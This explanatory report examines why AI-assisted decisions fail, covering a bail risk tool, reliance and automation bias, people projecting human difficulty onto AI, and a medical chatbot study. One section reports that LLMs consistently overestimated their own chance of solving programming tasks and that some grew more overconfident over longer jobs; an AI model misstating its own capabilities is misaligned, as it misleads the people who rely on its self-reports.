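# How Misjudged AI Capabilities and Missing Social Context Make AI-Assisted Decisions Fail

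## How an AI-assisted decision is made and how its failures are measured

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The output may be a risk score, a ranking, a recommendation or a written answer. Researchers usually call it advice because the person is free to reject it. Doctors use such advice when reading scans, lenders when weighing loan applications, and some judges when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. The systems range from points tables that a clerk could fill in by hand to large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language, as chatbots do.

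Institutions keep a person in charge partly for legal and ethical reasons and partly in the hope that person and machine will catch each other's mistakes, but often they don't. The person may overestimate or underestimate the system, and the system may lack facts about the case that anyone in the room could see.

Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, identify three requirements. The AI has to add something to what the person can do alone. The person needs an accurate mental model of the AI, meaning beliefs about when it will be right or wrong. A doctor, for instance, should know for which diseases and patient groups a diagnostic system predicts well. The person and the AI also need a workable way to interact, which depends on when the advice appears and how much information comes with it.

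### One bail decision, step by step

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees newly arrested people at a first appearance hearing and sets the terms of their release. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe how such a hearing ran during their randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk-scoring tool for US courts.

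After someone is arrested and the case has a court number, employees of the clerk's office search online records and calculate the PSA from nine factors covering criminal history and age. It does not use race or gender. The tool gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. With a signature bond, the arrestee signs a promise to return and pays nothing, while cash bail requires a deposit before release.

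The judge receives all this as a printout, along with a police officer's affidavit about the incident. The defence lawyer may mention how long the arrestee has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there. The prosecutor may add details of the arrest. State law requires the judge to consider ties to the community, which the PSA doesn't cover. How much the printout influences the judge depends on how reliable the judge thinks it is. After the judge decides, the outcome is whether the arrestee turns up in court and stays out of trouble over the following months.

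Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, supply a compact notation for these steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| X | recorded data, open to both tool and judge | past convictions, missed court dates, age |
| U | unobservables: facts the judge can see and the tool's data lack | the affidavit, a job, a family nearby |
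| ε | noise: cues that sway the judge and carry little or no information | the arrestee's demeanour, the judge's fatigue |
| Ŷ_M = f(X) | machine prediction | the PSA scores |
| Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε) | human prediction | the judge's own estimate of the risk |
| D | final decision | signature bond or cash bail |
| Y | outcome | a missed court date or a new crime, or neither |

The letters f and g stand for the rules by which the tool and the judge turn information into a prediction. The judge has more information than the tool, but also more that could mislead. U and ε are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list expressions of remorse under U, but remorse belongs there only if it predicts something, and a judge cannot easily find out whether it does.

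D also depends on more than a prediction. A judge passing sentence may consider deterrence or just punishment as well as risk, so an observer can't infer Ŷ_H from D alone. Researchers call this the omitted-payoff problem.

### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public debate tends to treat as one. The first is how well the tool predicts, meaning how close Ŷ_M comes to Y. The second is whether it predicts better than people, meaning whether Ŷ_M is closer to Y than Ŷ_H is. The third is whether people decide better with the tool than without it, which requires comparing D_H, the decision of the unaided judge, with D_H+M, the decision of the judge who has seen the advice.

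Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A tool can predict fairly well without outperforming judges, and a tool that outperforms them in a head-to-head comparison may still not improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it. The review borrows a comparison with drug trials, in which a compound must first show basic safety, then do well against a placebo or the current treatment, and finally improve patients' health at scale.

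If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is more than 95% accurate but useless. Validation studies therefore tend to report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA, so these tools rank people better than guessing would, but far from perfectly.

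The other two questions are hard to answer because researchers see the relevant outcome only for some cases, a problem called selective labels. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. The records of released people with the same X can't reliably fill this gap if the judge imposed bail because of something in U, since the two groups then differ in a way that matters for the outcome.

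*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dane County trial to get around this for the third question. The judge received the PSA only when the case number ended in an even digit, so assignment was effectively random. Both groups of cases should therefore contain the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The share of needless cash bail is that share minus the share of people who got a signature bond and did behave well. The first share is unknown, but because it is the same in both groups, it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The researchers could therefore calculate how much the tool changed the judge's error rate (hardly at all, in this trial) without knowing the error rate itself. The tool never decided any cases alone, so for the PSA without a judge they could calculate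 only upper and lower bounds.

### Reliance, automation bias and synergy

If a good tool doesn't improve decisions, something has gone wrong between the advice and the decision. The basic term for describing this is reliance, which means what people do with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system but still have to use it. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

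Agreement with the advice is a poor measure of its influence on decisions. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures for Dane County, the judge's decision matched the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in about 76% of cases where the judge had seen it and about 70% where the judge had not, so most of the agreement was not due to the advice.

For this reason, many experimenters ask for an answer both before and after they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the informative cases, in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. These cases give two rates, which are how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. Ideally, both would be 1.

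People who resist most bad advice may also reject most helpful corrections. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that non-experts doing an art task accepted an average of 31% of helpful corrections and resisted 67% of bad advice. Professionals doing a dermatology task resisted an average of 85% of bad advice but accepted only 10% of helpful corrections. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, which looks more like general wariness than skill at spotting errors.

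*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that many real decisions don't include the independent first answer that the two-step method requires, because the advice arrives together with the case. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step or multi-step design, and 20 recruited lay people. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from lay people who answered before seeing the advice, an order that many professionals never follow.

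Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice with too little checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing software, found both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect or missing ones raised them by 86.6% compared with having no alerts.

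Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and set the error rate themselves, so these percentages measure responses to supposed AI advice and can't be applied to clinical practice.

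Overreliance is a count of the times people accept an AI system's wrong output, and automation bias is one explanation for it. A doctor who checks a wrong diagnosis carefully and still accepts it has overrelied without automation bias. The European Union's AI Act comes close to equating the two, since the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes automation bias as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

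Synergy, which Steyvers and Kumar call complementarity, occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews the experiments on such pairs. MIT Sloan's report on their research distinguishes synergy from augmentation, in which the pair does better than the person alone. A weak forecaster with a strong tool can achieve augmentation by copying the tool, without contributing anything. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), synergy is well documented where a statistician combines separate human and machine judgements. It is much less clear when and why synergy arises where a person reads the AI's advice and then decides.

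### The accuracy of the pair

For a yes-or-no decision, a short formula links these ideas. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that the person accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The final decision is right in two situations. Either the advice was right and the person accepted it, which happens in a share p·a of cases, or the advice was wrong and the person rejected it, which happens in a share (1−p)(1−b). With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one. So

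joint accuracy = p·a + (1−p)(1−b).

Schoeffer and colleagues write this sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides, where an override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Out of 100 cases, the person accepts right advice in 72 and rejects wrong advice in 6. The pair gets 78 right, two fewer than the AI alone. If the person alone would have got 70 right, this is augmentation without synergy.

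To be more accurate than the AI alone, the pair must gain more from good overrides than it loses from bad ones: (1−p)(1−b) > p(1−a). With p = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.08, so b must be below 0.6. This means the person must catch more than 40% of the AI's mistakes to make up for the good advice they reject. This gets harder as the AI improves. With a still at 0.9, b must be below 0.1 when p = 0.9. When p = 0.95, no value of b is low enough, because the pair would be right only 90.5% of the time even if the person caught every mistake.

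A person who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts both at the same rate, so a = b. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that such a person can't outperform an AI that is better than chance, and can match it only by accepting everything. The overall acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how accurate the decisions are. If the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and the person accepts seven recommendations out of ten, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the decisions can be correct, depending on which seven the person accepts.

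In the worked case, accepting all of the AI's advice would have raised the person's score to 80, even though a simple count of errors (14 pieces of wrong advice accepted, 8 pieces of right advice rejected) makes overreliance look like the main problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note the same contradiction in published experiments and trace it to the habit of judging each acceptance by how it turned out. They propose looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often the person sides with the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would do so given the same information. They then divide any shortfall in the result into the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Telling people the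 AI's accuracy may correct the first problem, but it doesn't help them identify the bad recommendations.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which few judges would accept. It also requires someone to know the right answer. Experimenters can set tasks with known answers, but in a bail court the outcome is observed only for defendants who are released. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, p, a and b are all uncertain.

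### Wrong beliefs and missing context

Steyvers and Kumar observe that a pair can fall short of synergy because the person uses the advice badly or because combining the two judgments could not have improved the result. No improvement is possible when one partner is much more accurate and the two make largely the same mistakes. What a person can add therefore depends a good deal on U, the facts missing from the tool's data.

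This creates two sources of failure, which need different remedies. First, the judge, or the county that bought the tool, may misjudge how accurate f is or for which cases it is accurate. Better information about the tool can correct this. Second, the tool may lack context. A prediction made from X can't reflect a job or a family that nobody recorded, however well the judge understands f. The remedy is either better data or a person who knows the missing fact and is free to act on it.

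In practice the two are connected. A judge who wrongly assumes that the PSA covers family and work may treat a high score as final, even after the defence lawyer has described the arrestee's steady job. A judge who knows what went into the score can weigh the job separately, but still has to guess how much it should count.

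## How people form beliefs about what an AI can do

A judge can look up the nine factors the Public Safety Assessment covers, but there is no similar list of the questions a large language model will get right. Users can ask about tax, poetry and chest pain in the same text box, and they have to infer how well the model handles each from an answer or two, their general opinion of AI, the tone of the reply or something a colleague said.

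People tend to judge what an AI can do by what they know about other people. In the 1960s, a chatbot called ELIZA impressed its users with "talk therapy" that ran on simple rules. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used the name "ELIZA effect" for people's readiness to credit even a simple machine with a mind. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found a continuing debate over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike mind.

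### Human projection

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) defines human projection as the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. The paper models this tendency and derives testable predictions from the model.

The model starts with how people judge competence in general. They assume that whoever is doing the tasks has a single level of ability, that each task has a level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind to score standardised tests. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, because able people rarely fail it, and succeeding at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, because less able people rarely manage it.

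Suppose a solver is either strong or weak, and the observer thinks both equally likely. A strong solver gets 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80% and 20%. One failure on an easy task lowers the chance that the solver is strong from 50% to 20%, while a failure on a hard task lowers it only to 33%. A success on an easy task raises it to 54%, and a success on a hard task raises it to 75%.

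Projection comes in when the observer applies this reasoning to a machine. Let δ_H be a task's difficulty for people and δ_A its difficulty for the AI. The observer behaves as if the difficulty for the AI were

λδ_H + (1−λ)δ_A,

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (only human difficulty counts). Dreyfuss and Raux show that this formula can come from sensible reasoning under uncertainty. The observer takes human difficulty as a first guess, gets a noisy impression of how hard the task is for the machine, and averages the two. The noisier the impression, the larger λ becomes, so on this account newcomers to AI should project more than experts.

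To test the model, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor guide to AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while people averaged 67%. But it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including sums that almost everyone can do.

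Then 911 people predicted how ChatGPT had done on a selection of these problems, and a separate group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done. Participants tried each problem themselves before giving a percentage chance of success, and accurate predictions earned a small bonus. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, the predicted success rate fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT, though accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy ones and underestimated it on the hard ones.

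Some of the difference between the slopes seems to come from a belief that machines are better at maths, so the gentler slope for ChatGPT may not mean that people project only partly. Among the tenth of the human-predicting group who were most optimistic about people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 for ChatGPT.

Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their prediction for another. As the model predicts, success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. The problem's difficulty affected these revisions about half as much after a failure as after a success.

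ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its record on school maths is weak evidence about current systems. How participants formed their expectations is a separate finding. Projecting human difficulty onto an AI would give accurate predictions if the same tasks were hard for it as for people, and wrong ones otherwise, so Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist on calling projection an error. Someone who knows little about a system can get a quick first estimate by imagining how a person would do. Learning about each kind of task separately would eventually be more accurate but might take much longer.

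### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing decisions

Projection can persist even when people see plenty of results. Dreyfuss and Raux set up a delegation experiment with easy problems, of which people solve 78%, and hard ones, of which people solve 23%. The AI solves 66% of both. With 100 problems of each kind, the possible arrangements give these results:

| Who does the work | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 200 |
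|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 78 | 23 | 101 |
| AI does everything | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 78 | 66 | 144 |
| AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 66 | 23 | 89 |

A hypothetical manager projects fully, knows how well people do, and happens to start with the best arrangement, in which the AI gets the hard problems and people get the easy ones. The AI solves 66% of the hard problems, far more than people do, so the manager concludes that it is more able than people. A more able solver should also do better on easy problems, so the manager expects the AI to beat people's 78% there and hands those over too.

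The results on the easy problems are then disappointing, but the manager doesn't go back to splitting the work. The manager believes that no solver can be better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones, and so can only look for the single level of ability that best fits both sets of results. The AI keeps all the work if that level is above the human one and loses all of it if it is below.

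A manager who first tries the AI on easy problems does worse. The AI solves 66% of them while people solve 78%, so the manager concludes that the AI is less able and stops using it. The manager then gets no new evidence to correct the mistake, and the total stays at 101. Dreyfuss and Raux prove more generally that, under full projection, not using the AI at all is always a stable outcome, however good the AI may be, and that splitting the work is never stable. They also show that when the technology improves over time, projection first delays its adoption and then leads people to use it even for tasks that humans do better.

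The experiment had 117 participants. Over 60 rounds, they assigned each problem to a person or the AI, saw whether their choice had succeeded, and earned a little money for each success. They then decided who should solve a final 10 problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal language. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group assigned every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best split was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

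Most participants therefore still found the split with Morgan, which shouldn't happen if people project fully. The proof describes an extreme case, and real people seem to project to varying degrees. The neutral presentation also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, but the difference in all-AI choices remained after the researchers controlled for this.

The evidence that a neutral presentation helps people find the best split is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer chose the AI for every problem when the presentation was neutral, but the best split did not become more common, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard. The 55% and 73% figures come from the second sample, in which the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

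### Underestimates and algorithm aversion

Studies conflict on whether people avoid automated advice or prefer it. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain this conflict, since it can make people either too optimistic or too pessimistic about a system. People may expect too much of a system after seeing it do something that humans find hard. If it makes a mistake that no competent person would make, they may stop using it even when its overall record is good.

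Their field experiment shows how this can happen outside a maths test. ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting, has a chatbot called Dewey, which matches each question to a stored one and shows an answer that staff have checked. When the match is wrong, the parent gets good advice about something else. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could easily mistake the question for one about installation and could hardly mistake it for one about baby food.

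Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges like this. A separate group of parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more understandable mistake. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Of these participants, 451 saw bad answers that were understandable mistakes, and the other 454 saw strange ones.

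Strange mistakes by the chatbot Dewey reduced participants' belief in its accuracy by 80% more than understandable mistakes did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on beliefs and choices is much better established than the effect on use.

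Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in quality can't explain the gap in their beliefs. If a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, we could reasonably assume that they weren't listening and might do it again. But Dewey chooses answers by a similarity score that only partly matches what people mean by "similar", so a strange match isn't necessarily a sign of more mistakes to come.

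People can also underestimate a system without seeing it fail. In the maths experiment, participants expected ChatGPT to do badly on the hardest problems because people do. In an AI-assisted decision, this could lead someone to reject good advice when they most need it.

### From one answer to the next

People also have to decide which tasks are related, since a right answer in one subject may be weak evidence of ability in another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people making this judgement. Each respondent estimated the chance that an LLM would answer one question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks on subjects such as law, literature and logic.

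For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs more likely to have an effect. The changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict them with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to explore pairs that nobody had rated. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry makes people doubt the LLM on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect in arithmetic.

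Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted, on average, a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer to a simple colour question would barely raise expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would lower them. Dreyfuss and Raux's model implies the same, because failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

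These beliefs affect results because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. On any fixed test, the second model does at least as well as the first. But users of the first may quickly see its limits and give it only arithmetic problems, which it always gets right. Users of the second may assume that it can do all of maths. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

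Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but failed a basic arithmetic question. Respondents who saw the correct economics answer became more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right.

Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well eight LLMs matched people's expectations when the stakes were low and when they were high. If using a wrong answer is no worse than missing a right one, it makes sense to use the model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If using a wrong answer is 99 times as bad, the user should be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold it had the lowest, 0.379, while a much smaller model, Alpaca 7B, had the highest, 0.392.

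That reversal is weak evidence about these particular models, and newer models have since surpassed them. The gap at the strict threshold is tiny, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would believe. But the example of the two imaginary models doesn't depend on the ranking. A more capable model can still give worse results if people use it for the wrong things.

### General opinions and single cases

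A doctor or loan officer has to judge the system again with every new case, and brings a general opinion of it each time. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, describe the result as a weighted average:

judgement of the case = w × general belief + (1−w) × impression from the case.

The larger w is, the closer a person's judgment of each case stays to their general belief. Someone with a large w will treat an unusual case much like any other, even if its details suggest that the system will perform poorly.

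In one experiment, 240 people in the United States saw a person's age, education, occupation and working hours. They could either judge for themselves whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year or leave the case to an AI that was 77% accurate. Before they started, participants rated their own ability and the AI's. Then, for each of 12 cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to judging it. They got no feedback during the experiment.

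General beliefs continued to influence the case-by-case ratings, especially when people rated themselves. Once participants saw an actual case, their ratings of the AI rose by about 10 points on average, while their self-ratings hardly changed. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism", though the ratings were optimistic only relative to participants' earlier opinion. Average case-by-case ratings of the AI were between 68% and 75%, slightly below its real accuracy, although ratings of suitability may not be comparable with accuracy. The general and case-by-case questions used different scales, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because the scale changed in the same way for self-ratings, which stayed level.

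Some participants also received charts showing how accurate the AI was for different groups of people. For those who received only these charts, the rise shrank to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. For those who also received charts about incomes, the rise was 8.5 points. More information did not reliably make the general opinion and the individual judgements agree. The differences between the two also affected who handled a case more than whether the answer was right.

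### Confident wording and models' own estimates

People often take a confident tone as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. This is risky with an LLM because companies can change a model's tone without changing its knowledge. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the cautious voice of many AI assistants comes partly from product settings and instructions and is not fixed in the underlying model. Lin also cites user studies in which humanlike interface features changed how people judged accuracy and risk.

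Spitzer and Holstein describe earlier research in which seeing an AI's stated confidence changed people's confidence in their own judgements, and the change lasted after the AI was no longer present. If the AI's confidence is misplaced, people could misjudge both themselves and the system.

People can also ask the model whether it can do the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't, so the estimates were of some use. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence declined as the models became more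 capable.

The researchers also offered the models nine programming contracts in sequence. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts after some failures and made much more money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting them at about the same rate and roughly broke even. The models that improved mainly became more cautious and got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. All of them still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%.

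On longer programming jobs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leading systems have since overtaken. In the tests on single tasks and contracts, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a problem before estimating their chances of success. The amount of overconfidence may well be different now. Still, a model's claim that it can do something needs checking against its record on similar tasks.

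### Common misconceptions about LLMs

People also rely on general ideas about how LLMs work. Lin calls these folk theories and argues that researchers and policymakers, as well as the public, hold them. Each theory is based on a real feature of the technology, which people mistake for the whole explanation.

| Misconception | What is true | Mistake it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Their basic training consists of predicting the next piece of text | Ignoring what a finished system can do, for instance with search or other tools |
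| They produce the average of the internet | They learn patterns from a huge body of text | Assuming that answers have to be bland, when different prompts or settings could change them |
| They just repeat their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every answer as copied, and overlooking the specific risk of memorised text |
| They remember everything about the user, or nothing | The model itself stays fixed during use, but the product may store information separately | Expecting the system to learn from a chat, or assuming that it keeps nothing |
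| Safety training is a filter that can be removed | Companies can put separate filters around a model, but training changes the model itself | Assuming that the training can be undone without affecting anything else |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Crediting them with beliefs and intentions, or dismissing what they can do |

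Some of these beliefs directly affect AI-assisted decisions. A doctor who corrects a chatbot's mistake on Monday may expect it to get the same point right on Tuesday. Whether it does depends on what the product stores and reuses, which the doctor probably can't tell from the conversation. Someone who thinks of an LLM as mere autocomplete may reject good advice, while someone who thinks it reasons like a person has good reason to assume it has other human abilities.

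Lin finds similar ideas in academic publishers' policies. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, for example, describe LLMs as unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all-or-nothing, and suggests asking how reliably a particular system does a particular task. Lin argues from examples, so the article doesn't establish how common each misconception is or how many bad decisions it causes.

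### Why experience with one model is a poor guide to another

The models in the early experiments are obsolete, but today's leading models still have uneven abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. A user who took high test scores as proof of general ability would have expected those two to do better.

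Models also differ greatly in what they do when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of questions on subjects including business, health and law. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions and scores accuracy and guessing separately. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

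wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. A model that always responded "I don't know" would score 0%, and one that always gave a wrong answer would score 100%.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard showed a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the latter at medium effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67. This implies it got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

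Someone used to Gemini 4 Argon might reasonably expect a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. When Claude Fable 5.2 lacks a fact, it more often gives a wrong answer. It still gave more correct answers than any other model, and more than six correct answers for every wrong one, but its users have more reason than Argon's to check answers on obscure points.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy, but an accuracy ranking doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much either, because any model can keep its rate low by declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

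A user's experience can go out of date even if they stay with one company. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Those scores are not directly comparable with current ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. But a doctor who decided in 2025 how far to trust a chatbot, and hasn't tested it since, is relying on experience with a different model.

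## How organisations misjudge what a system will do in use

A hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot can look at test results, and LLMs now get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But most tests give the system a complete question and score its reply. Patients have to write the question themselves and then decide what to do with the answer.

The formula for joint accuracy treats p, the AI's accuracy, as fixed and accounts only for what people do with the answer. A fixed p is reasonable for the Public Safety Assessment, because clerks fill it in from court records. But a chatbot's accuracy depends on what the user tells it, so p can fall before anyone accepts or rejects its advice.

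### A medical chatbot with and without its users

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the losses at both stages in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

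The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

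| Who names at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

On their own, the models averaged 94.9%. That rate fell by about 26 points when participants described the symptoms, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. A buyer going by the top row would have chosen Llama 3, whose rate fell the most in conversation.

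To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario described stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

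Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. Only one of them said the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants had all the facts but didn't know which mattered. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

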